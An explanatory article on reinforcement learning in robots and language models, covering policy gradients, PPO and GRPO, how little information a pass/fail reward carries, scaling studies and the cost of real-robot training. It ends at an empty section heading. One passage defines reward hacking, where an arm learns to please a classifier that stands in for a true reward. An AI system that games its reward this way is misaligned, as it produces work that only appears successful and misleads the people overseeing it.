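# Reinforcement learning from reward in robots and language models: sample inefficiency, unsafe exploration and unclear credit

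## How a system learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have applied it to simulated walking robots, video games and real robot arms. Since about 2022 developers have also used it late in the training of language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) divides this recent history into three overlapping phases: developers first trained models on human ratings of single answers, then on maths and programming problems with checkable answers, and then on long tasks in which the model browses the web or writes and runs software.

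The same few concepts describe all of these cases, and two small tasks can introduce them. A robot arm tries to push a peg into a hole, and a language model tries to solve a maths problem. Each attempt ends with a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

### The peg and the maths problem

In *PAKT* (2026), Johannsmeier and Narang of the chip company NVIDIA trained a real arm on insertion tasks of the first kind. A neural network receives two images from cameras on the arm's wrist, along with the gripper's position, orientation and velocity. Ten times a second, it outputs a small change in position and orientation, which a lower-level controller turns into motion. In the peg task of *RLIF* (2023), a study of how robots can learn from human corrections, an attempt lasts at most 50 such commands, or five seconds. It succeeds if the peg ends up in its matching hole within a set tolerance.

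The network here is the *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Because actions are chosen by probability, the arm may do different things on two tries from the same starting position, and the system learns from those differences. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the start to the final score. The *reward* is the number that scores an action or a whole episode, in this case the 1 or 0 at the end.

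A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Zhang's formulation of the maths task, the situation is the problem plus every token written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward comes only after the last token. The policy is the language model, which computes a probability for every possible next token. An answer to a school-level word problem is about 500 tokens long, and an answer to a hard competition problem can exceed 30,000. A maths episode may therefore contain tens of thousands of actions, compared with a few dozen in a peg episode, but each episode yields only one reward.

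### Return, value and advantage

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode. Robot researchers usually discount it by multiplying each reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a peg that goes in at step 20 is worth about 0.82 at the start of the episode and one that goes in at step 50 about 0.61, so the arm gets a higher return by inserting the peg sooner. Developers of language models normally leave the discount out because, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they care about the answer as a whole and not about its separate tokens. The return for the maths problem is therefore just the final 1 or 0.

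The *value* of a situation is the return to expect, on average, if the current policy carries on from there. With a 1-or-0 reward and no discount, value is a probability of success. At the very start of a task it equals the *pass rate*, the probability that one attempt by the current policy succeeds. Say that the pass rate on the peg is 0.2. Once the tip of the peg rests against the rim of the hole, the value might be 0.6, and after the gripper has dropped the peg it is close to 0. (These figures are invented, for illustration.)

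The *advantage* of an action is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average return from the same situation. It is written A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of that situation. If the value at the rim is 0.6 and a straight push from there leads to success nine times in ten, the push has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A sideways jerk that leaves a one-in-ten chance of success has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The same definition applies to the maths problem, where one token may begin a sound argument and another an arithmetic error.

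The true values and advantages are unknown during training, so the learner has to estimate them from the episodes it has produced. Much of the difference between algorithms is in how they make these estimates.

### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the expected return, usually written J. The policy's behaviour depends on its adjustable parameters, written together as θ, of which a large language model has billions. The gradient of J lists, for each parameter, how fast J would rise if that parameter rose a little. A training step moves every parameter a short way in the direction the gradient gives. The *policy gradient* is

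∇J = E [ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage A sets the sign and size of the move. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and one near zero barely changes its probability. Σ adds up these contributions over the steps of an episode, and E averages over many episodes from the current policy.

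With this formula, the learner never has to differentiate through the dynamics of its environment, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and this explains much of the method's appeal. Expected return is a sum over all possible episodes, each one's return multiplied by its probability. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of expected return can be estimated by averaging over sampled episodes. The logarithm of an episode's probability splits into separate terms for the starting position, each response of the environment, and each choice by the policy. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the rest drop out of the gradient. The learner therefore needs no equations for the friction between peg and hole, and can learn by making attempts and recording the scores.

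### One update by hand

A policy with a single parameter, θ, keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, and picks the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). This is the two-option case of the softmax function, which language models use to turn raw scores into probabilities. The right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, so the expected reward is p.

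If the probability p of the right answer starts at 0.2, the gradient of p with respect to θ is p × (1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A step of size 1 adds 0.16 to θ, which raises p to about 0.227. Sampling gives the same gradient on average. The model answers correctly one time in five, and then the reward is 1 and the gradient of log p is 0.8. The other four times, the reward is 0 and the sample contributes nothing, so the average is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

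If p starts at 0.001, the gradient is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, and the same step moves the probability to about 0.001001. It takes about a thousand exact steps to raise the probability from 0.001 to 0.2, then seven more to pass 0.5.

Policies with more than one parameter can also start slowly. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that exact policy gradient steps converge on the best action in a one-situation problem with any number of options, but the guarantee depends on how much probability the policy gives that action during learning. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) extends the analysis to sampled rewards. The learner still converges on the best action, but it can plateau for a long time first. The paper describes a problem in which the length of the plateau grows in inverse proportion to the starting probability of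 the best action.

### Why algorithms subtract a baseline

The simplest policy gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. In its plainest form, it multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the return instead of the advantage. The resulting gradient estimates are correct on average but vary widely from batch to batch. If every reward were 100 or 101, each update would push hard to make the actions just taken more likely, and the useful difference of 1 would emerge only after averaging many samples.

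The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a reference level that does not depend on the action taken. For the earlier model with p = 0.2, the baseline can be its average reward, 0.2. A right answer then contributes (1 − 0.2) × 0.8 = 0.64. A wrong answer, which contributed nothing before, now contributes (0 − 0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, a small push in the correct direction. The average is still 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, but the variance of a single sample falls from about 0.102 to about 0.058.

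The average stays the same because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and multiplying that sum by a constant still gives 0. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the proof in one line. A natural baseline is the value of the situation. The return minus this value estimates the advantage, which is why the advantage appears in the formula above.

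### PPO and GRPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to learn more from each batch of episodes. Without a limit, repeated updates on one batch often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, usually in several parallel copies of the task. A learned value function, often a second network, estimates the return to expect at each step, and PPO computes advantages by comparing what happened with those estimates. It then makes several passes over the batch, tracking the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio has moved more than a set margin, typically 0.2, in the direction the advantage favours, that action stops contributing to the update. For example, an action with a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.2 stops contributing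 once its new probability passes 0.24. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1, PPO with this clipping averaged 0.82. The same method without any limit averaged −0.39, mostly because it failed badly on one of the tasks.

For a language model, the value function adds substantial memory and computation because it is typically another network of about the same size as the policy. It is also hard to train when the only score comes after the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which needs no value function. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, each answer is scored, and the group's average score serves as the baseline. If one answer in five is right, the average is 0.2, and subtracting it gives 0.8 for the right answer and −0.2 for each wrong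 one. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, here 0.4, to get advantages of 2 and −0.5. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the update uses the same clipping as PPO. DeepSeek trained its model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each, and the model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lone success on a hard problem count for twice as much as a success on a problem that half the group gets right, where the advantages are only 1 and −1. According to *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), recent work has found that the division biases the objective without improving results, and some developers omit it. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and on how varied its rewards are. If all the answers get the same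 score, every advantage is zero.

Training on real robot arms often uses a related family of methods. Johannsmeier and Narang train one network to estimate Q, the expected return of an action in a situation, and shift the policy towards actions with high estimates. This allows the system to store old episodes, including human demonstrations, and learn from them again, whereas PPO and GRPO use a batch for a few updates and then collect a new one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes real-world robot experiments as slow and expensive, which makes reusing episodes valuable on hardware. The formulas differ from the policy gradient, but the learner still works from episodes and a final reward of 1 or 0.

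### Learning from an example instead

The main alternative to learning from reward is imitation, in which the learner copies examples of the right action. Next-token prediction produces a base model, which is a language model before any reinforcement learning. At each position in a large body of text, training raises the probability of the token that came next. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with example answers to chosen prompts. Robot researchers call their version behaviour cloning, and their examples are a human operator's recorded movements.

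*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares the objectives for imitation and policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which look very similar. Both involve gradients of the log probabilities of tokens, but imitation takes the tokens from a supplied answer and gives them all full weight, while the policy gradient takes them from an answer the model wrote itself and multiplies by the reward. If the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline, reinforcement learning trains the model to imitate its own successful answers.

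In the single-parameter model, the gradient depends heavily on where the answers come from. If a teacher supplies the right answer, the gradient of log p is 1 − p, without the factor of p.

| Starting probability of the right answer | Gradient from reward | Probability after one step | Gradient from imitation | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.227 | 0.8 | 0.357 |
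| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001001 | 0.999 | 0.0027 |

A model that starts with a 0.001 probability of giving the right answer passes 0.5 after eight imitation steps, but needs roughly a thousand steps when it learns from reward. The imitation update lacks the factor p, which is how often the learner finds the right answer unaided, so a demonstration is most useful when p is low.

The comparison somewhat favours imitation because it assumes a teacher who knows the right answer and has time to give it. A robot policy trained to copy demonstrations also makes small errors that lead it into situations no demonstration covered, where it makes larger ones. Teachers make mistakes too. In a pilot study, Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated arm and take over when they saw fit. Their corrections scored worse than the choices of a reference policy trained on the task reward, though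 the scores came from a value function trained along with that policy, which probably biased the result in its favour. A learner that imitates has no direct way to improve on its teacher, whereas one that learns from reward can settle on any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour nobody demonstrated.

### Where the reward comes from

Somebody has to build the source of the 1 or 0, and there are three kinds to draw on.

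- **A program.** Morris and colleagues reward a maths answer only if it matches the reference answer exactly. For code, the program can be a set of software tests.
- **A sensor.** In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019), a robot arm plugs in a USB connector and earns its reward when the connector makes electrical contact.
- **A person's judgement.** People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict which one they would prefer, the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

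Rewards often combine a trained model with a fixed rule. No simple sensor registers that a memory module is properly seated, so Johannsmeier and Narang use a trained classifier that assesses what the robot observes, and the policy receives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.85. The arm learns to produce results that the classifier scores highly, which are correct insertions only as long as the classifier is right.

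*Reward hacking* is earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The *oversight burden* of a training run is the human and machine effort needed to know what the system is learning and to prevent harm during the run. In the NVIDIA experiments, this includes the work of an operator who watches the arm and, whenever its behaviour looks unsafe or poor, pauses the policy by holding down a button and guides the arm by hand.

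Learning from reward has three weaknesses. A reward carries little information, at most one bit when the score is 1 or 0, however long the episode was. The learner must also explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, which is unsafe when the trial itself does harm. Finally, a score for a whole episode does not show which of a robot's fifty movements or a language model's ten thousand tokens earned it, a difficulty called the credit assignment problem.

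## How much a reward tells the learner

Information theory measures, in bits, how much a learner can learn from an observation. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely. More generally, an outcome that had probability q carries −log₂(q) bits, so unlikely outcomes carry more information than likely ones. This measure sets an upper limit on what a learner can learn from a demonstration or a reward, although training algorithms usually extract less.

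### A shown answer and a pass/fail score

Suppose that a maths problem has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p, its pass rate. A teacher who shows the model that answer supplies −log₂(p) bits. If the model instead has to guess and then receives a 1 or a 0, the amount depends on the result. A pass carries −log₂(p) bits, as much as the demonstration, because the model now knows the answer. A fail carries only −log₂(1 − p) bits, because it rules out one guess and leaves the others open. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the average:

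H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is the entropy of the score. It peaks at one bit when p is 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

At a pass rate of 0.001, a demonstration of a correct answer carries about 10 bits and a score carries about 0.011 bits on average, so the learner would need roughly 870 scored attempts to get as much information as from one demonstration. At a pass rate of 0.5, a demonstration and a score each carry one bit.

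| Pass rate | Bits in a shown answer | Average bits in a pass/fail score | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 | 85% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 85% |

In the bottom two rows, the figure for the score is higher than the figure for the answer only because the two formulas measure different things. The formula for the answer gives the information in one particular right answer, while the formula for the score averages over possible results. When both are averaged, seeing the right answer always gives at least as much information as seeing a score. For example, if a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these are also the true chances that each is right, seeing the right answer gives 1.30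 bits on average, and guessing and then seeing a score gives 0.89. With only two candidates the amounts are equal, because ruling out one reveals that the other is right.

The gap between seeing the right answer and receiving a score for a guess is widest for a learner that knows nothing. A model that picks uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gains 16.6 bits from seeing the right next token, but only about 0.0002 bits from each scored guess. It needs some 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right token once, so learning a language from scratch this way would be impractical.

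Some commentators plot information against the logarithm of the pass rate, assuming that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. On such a plot, a score is about as informative as an answer only in a narrow range at the very end of training. The assumption is doubtful, because the scaling laws behind it describe a model's prediction error on text, and pass rates need not follow them. But the one-parameter model in the previous section supports a similar conclusion without this assumption, since nearly all of its training steps were needed to raise the pass rate from a very low level.

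### When every attempt fails

GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average, loses even more information at low pass rates. With 16 attempts at a problem and a pass rate of 0.001, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999¹⁶, or 98%. Every advantage is then zero, so the group contributes no gradient. The algorithm discards the roughly 0.02 bits of information that sixteen failures carry.

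About one group in 63 contains a success. If there is exactly one, GRPO's scaling gives it an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the 15 failures about −0.26. The learner therefore gets nothing from dozens of groups and then a large update from a single episode, which may have succeeded by luck. Besides providing little information on average, such rare successes add variance, so two training runs with the same settings can receive very different updates depending on when a success turns up.

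Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used groups of this size, with 48 maths problems and 16 answers to each in every update. If every problem in such a batch had a pass rate of 0.001, 46% of batches would contain no success. Real batches mix easy and hard problems, so less is wasted, but a group has zero advantages when its answers are all right as well as when they are all wrong. In early comparisons, leaving such groups out of the calculation improved the projected final pass rate, and so did permanently dropping any problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. When the researchers later removed the first change from their finished recipe, the projected final pass rate barely moved, so the main benefit of that change may be speed.

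Developers can also keep pass rates in the useful range by starting with easy tasks and raising the difficulty as the learner improves. In a two-player game, a system that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time at every stage, so the result of each game gives it close to one bit of information. Few other tasks automatically provide an evenly matched opponent.

Pass rates also fall quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task consists of 20 two-way choices, all of which must be right, and is scored only at the end. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes (2²⁰), and each further choice doubles the average number of episodes needed. On the same task, with the same reward, a policy that starts out getting each choice right nine times in ten succeeds in about one episode in eight. Process rewards are appealing because a separate score for each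 choice could reveal the whole correct sequence in one episode.

A computer can simulate a million failed attempts at a task, but a real robot arm making one attempt every five seconds without stopping would need almost two months. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) describes the amount of data that learners need as an obstacle to repeating their simulated results in real environments.

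### Episodes of ten thousand tokens or more

So far the comparison has counted bits per attempt. For a language model, each attempt at a hard problem is also expensive, since it runs to thousands of tokens. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated the combined effect in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). (AIGI is the university's AI Governance Initiative.)

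Ord begins with pretraining. At the very start, a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. For most of pretraining, the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain. As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's storage capacity, assuming about a trillion parameters, by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, and again gets about 3 bits per token.

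For reinforcement learning, Ord estimates the information per token from the length of an episode. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, generated about 12,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition, and the May 2025 version generated about 23,000. A single pass/fail score therefore supplies less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Software tasks that would take a person an hour or two need far more tokens, and Ord guesses that 2025 models generate about a million for each task. A pass/fail score on such a task supplies less than one bit per million tokens, compared with about 3 million bits from a million tokens of pretraining text.

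The Oxford AIGI essay qualifies these numbers in several ways. They are upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't guarantee that a model learns more. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value, because information about success at a task is always relevant to that task, while much of the text on the internet is of little use to anyone. The one-bit maximum applies only at a pass rate of 50%, and the score becomes less informative as a model approaches 99%, which is a problem for developers who want very reliable systems.

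Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and programming even though rewards carry little information. Ord's best guess is that the shortage of information limits the range of skills a system learns more than how good it gets at each one. Systems trained by reward alone have become superhuman at single games while learning little that helped with other games, and he expects language models to gain fewer skills they weren't trained for as developers rely more on reward. The bit counts don't establish this hypothesis.

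### Why a few bits can be enough

Another explanation is that most of the bits in a worked solution make no difference to whether the answer is right. To predict every token, a model has to learn the author's vocabulary, layout and order of presentation as well as the mathematics. A reward carries at most one bit, but if the grader is accurate, that bit is entirely about success.

How much a learner needs from the reward also depends on what it can already do. A pretrained model already has language, arithmetic and many ways of approaching a problem, so training may only need to shift probability from some of these to others. A network that learns a video game from scratch has to acquire perception, control and strategy from the score alone, which helps explain why such systems needed so many hours of play. On this view, the information ceiling is real but often isn't what limits learning.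 Progress should be fast on tasks where the model already succeeds some of the time, and very slow where success requires many unlikely steps.

Morris and colleagues give a more formal version of the same idea. With k attempts at a problem, the scores supply at most k · H(p) bits. The attempts contain far more text, but none of it would help the model improve without the scores. Over many attempts, updates consistently reinforce features of an answer that go along with success. Irrelevant features are reinforced in some updates and discouraged in others, so the effects on them tend to cancel out. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't separate the two kinds of feature in this way, because it treats every token of a demonstration as correct. If the argument is right, imitation should need more network capacity than learning from reward, since the model has to store the irrelevant details too.

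The experiment limited how much training could change the model. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7.6-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba. They froze all of its weights and trained only 13 numbers, each of which scales a fixed random pattern of changes applied across the network. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. The researchers trained the model on 7,500 school-level word problems, using GRPO in one set of runs and supervised fine-tuning on worked answers in another. For each method and size of update, they tried a range of learning rates, kept the best, and averaged over three runs.

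The model scored 76% on held-out problems before training. With 13 trainable parameters, GRPO raised this to 91% and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%. Supervised fine-tuning did best with at least a million trainable parameters.

The GRPO run made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes through the data, or about 90,000 episodes, so its scores could have supplied at most 90,000 bits. The 13 trainable parameters can hold only 208 bits, yet changing them produced most of the improvement. This is strong evidence against assuming that a low information ceiling means small gains. The result is consistent with the ceiling itself, since 208 bits is far below it. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning needs few attempts, because the number of trainable parameters limits only what a model can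 store, and finding the right values still took tens of thousands of episodes.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a second experiment in the same paper, the same starting model scored 88.2% on these word problems and 91.8% after training 13 numbers, a gain of under 4 points instead of 15. Harder tests leave more room to improve. The model's average across six mathematics benchmarks in that experiment rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when reinforcement learning could change every weight. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models for similar results. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mostly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics, and their demonstrations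 came from outside the model. Fine-tuning on a model's own answers might give different results.

One experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* avoids part of the Qwen problem by using Llama-3.1-8B. The company kept the model's original weights fixed and trained small add-on matrices. When the learning signal was a reward, even the smallest version, with about 3 million parameters, matched full training. The company had expected this after counting the bits of information the reward provides. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a predecessor of DeepSeek-R1 that learned its reasoning from reward, received at most 5.3 million bits (less than a megabyte) from 5.3 million episodes.

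Even a small change to a model can be hard to find directly with reinforcement learning. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on very few parameters often gives disappointing results because the reward is sparse. It therefore first trains a teacher model without that parameter limit, then trains a small set of parameters in a student model using the teacher's guidance on every token the student writes. The trained parameters still fit in a few kilobytes, but most of the search happens in the teacher.

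### Demonstrations and reward on the same task

A developer who could pay for demonstrations cannot tell from any of these results whether training with reward is worthwhile. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared demonstrations with reward on a single task, using the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

One benchmark contains 1,877 artificial troubleshooting cases. In each, the model reads the settings and logs of a failing AI training job, then has to name the fault, compute certain quantities and correct the settings. A program checks each part of the answer separately and gives partial credit. In a pilot, the untrained model scored 0.311 out of 1 on the harder cases. Training it on 1,200 correct example answers, in one pass, raised the score to 0.785. Training the same untrained model with GRPO, a reinforcement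 learning method, for 15 steps (about 1,900 episodes) gave a score of 0.314.

Fifteen steps is very short, so the main study used 60. Before the main runs began, the research question also changed to what reinforcement learning adds once a model has learned from demonstrations.

| Training | Harder cases | Cases with unfamiliar wording or variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| 60 GRPO steps only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
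| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then 60 GRPO steps | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The main comparison covered only types of case chosen in advance. For those types, GRPO after fine-tuning added 0.22 points out of 100 on the harder set (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51), which is not a detectable gain. On the unfamiliar cases it added 0.33 points (interval 0.02 to 0.68), which is probably a real but very small improvement.

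Low pass rates can't be the whole explanation, because partial credit gave even the untrained model an average score of about 0.3, and after fine-tuning no case averaged below 0.5. Sagtani and Garg suggest repetition instead. In 95 of the 160 harder cases that the fine-tuned model had not yet mastered, three separate answers received identical scores because the model kept making the same mistake. GRPO learns nothing from a group of identical scores, whether they are all 0 or all 0.7, so partial credit gives it more information only when scores within a group differ. This explanation is a hypothesis, since they measured the repetition during evaluation and not in the training groups.

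The setting favoured demonstrations. The example answers came from the program that generated the cases, so they were perfect and cost almost nothing, which is rarely true of human examples. The reinforcement learning was also brief and cautious, with one run at a low learning rate and about 7,700 episodes, roughly a twelfth of the number in the 13-parameter experiment. Computing for both stages cost $8.69 in total. A longer run or a larger model might well have gained more from reinforcement learning. The results are still a good reason to measure reinforcement learning against a fine-tuned model, because on the unfamiliar cases the full pipeline gained 51.8 points over the untrained model, and demonstrations alone accounted for 51.5 of them.

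### What more computing power buys

With a longer run, the question becomes how performance grows with the computing power spent. Khatri and colleagues studied this in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, where a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised chip. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems to an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

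Here C is the compute spent, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

In their largest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, B was about 1.7. At that value, a run makes about 2% of its eventual gain by a tenth of C_mid, half by C_mid, and 98% by ten times C_mid. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the later results. The fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 0.645, with an error margin of about 0.02. When they fitted a power law, the usual form for pretraining, to the same data, it gave a clearly wrong ceiling of 1.0.

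The curve is only weak evidence for the pass-rate argument, although it looks like the predicted pattern of slow progress at first and faster progress in the middle. The researchers chose the sigmoid because it suits a score that cannot exceed 1, and the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the average reward rose rapidly.

The ceiling also depends on the combination of model, data and method. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the final performance of the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. A method that does better in a short test can therefore do worse in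 a long one, and a run levelling off doesn't prove that nothing more can be learned from reward.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares using more computing power for reinforcement learning with using more for inference, which here means letting the finished model write more tokens before it answers. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot scores on a mathematics competition against the amount of computing power used in each way, on a logarithmic scale.

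A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. On a logarithmic scale, half the slope means that the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, roughly fits this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

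These gains were cheap at first because developers had spent so little on reinforcement learning. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in that spending, from 1% of the pretraining budget to 10%, raises the total cost of training by only about a tenth. Once the two budgets are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before this kind of scaling became too expensive. After that, he expected that most further gains would have to come from longer and costlier answers.

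*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, accepts part of this. For tasks that a model can solve at all by writing more, extra inference often does seem the better use of computing, and much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer answers useful. But the institute is cautious about the figure of 10,000, because it rests on slopes that an outsider read from a few points on OpenAI charts that left out the absolute amounts of computing. The figure also describes early methods. In comparisons by Khatri and colleagues, the slope of their improved recipe was more than twice that of GRPO, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, so later methods have probably improved.

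This objection is serious because Ord's ratio is very sensitive to the slope. If better methods doubled the slope for reinforcement learning, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise scores as much as a 10,000-fold increase does at the original slope. There are no public data on the slope for the newest models. The ratio also applies only to the middle of the curve, since adding either kind of compute improves scores less as they approach their ceiling.

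Epoch AI also disputes that inference will remain expensive. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Falling prices make long answers more affordable, but they don't by themselves increase how much a model learns from each reward.

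## What trial and error costs on robots

A robot arm makes one attempt at a time, at the speed its motors and the objects in front of it allow, whereas developers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. After each attempt, a person or a scripted motion has to reset the scene. Repeated contact wears out grippers and connectors, and one bad movement can break them. Someone also has to check whether the attempt worked. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) relied on people to mark episodes as successes or failures by hand. A learner can make up for uninformative rewards with many episodes, but on a robot each extra episode takes time and labour and wears the hardware.

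### Half a million grasps and a simulated century

Google's QT-Opt project (2018) ran seven robot arms for about four months to collect enough trials. The arms learned to pick objects out of bins and made over 580,000 real grasps, according to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). The task suited unattended practice because an arm could reset the scene by dropping each object back into the bin. A program compared camera images from before and after the drop to tell whether the gripper had held anything. The finished policy succeeded in 96% of its attempts on objects it had not been trained on.

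OpenAI avoided real episodes by training in a simulator. In 2018 it used PPO to teach a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block in its palm to a requested orientation. Simulated hands practised in parallel on about 6,000 processor cores and gathered roughly a hundred years of experience in 50 hours.

No simulator matches reality exactly, and a policy can come to depend on the differences. OpenAI addressed this with *domain randomisation*, in which the simulator drew new physical properties for each episode, such as the weight of the block, the friction of the fingers and the strength of the motors. A policy trained this way has to find movements that work across the whole range of properties, which may include those of the real hand. On the real hand, the policy reached a median of 13 orientations in a row before it failed, compared with zero for a policy trained without randomisation.

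The following year, OpenAI trained the hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, and the training system automatically widened the randomization ranges as the policy improved. Training took about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A conventional program chose which face to turn, and the policy supplied the finger movements. The hand solved the cube in 60% of trials when the solution took about 15 turns, and in 20% of trials with the hardest scrambles.

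Simulation works best for walking. A foot on hard ground is fairly easy to model, the next step can correct a small error in the last one, and a program can compute the reward from the simulated speed and posture. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues reported in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) that one graphics card could train a walking policy for a humanoid robot in 15 minutes, and that the policies worked on real robots.

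The approach is much weaker for tasks that involve tight contact or soft objects. Whether a memory card slides into its slot or jams depends on fractions of a millimetre and on how the card shifts in the gripper. Towels, cables and rubber belts change shape in ways that simulators reproduce slowly and imprecisely. Randomising a material's stiffness and friction doesn't help much if the simulator models its bending incorrectly. Many researchers therefore train these tasks on the real arm, with a person beside it.

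### HIL-SERL, step by step

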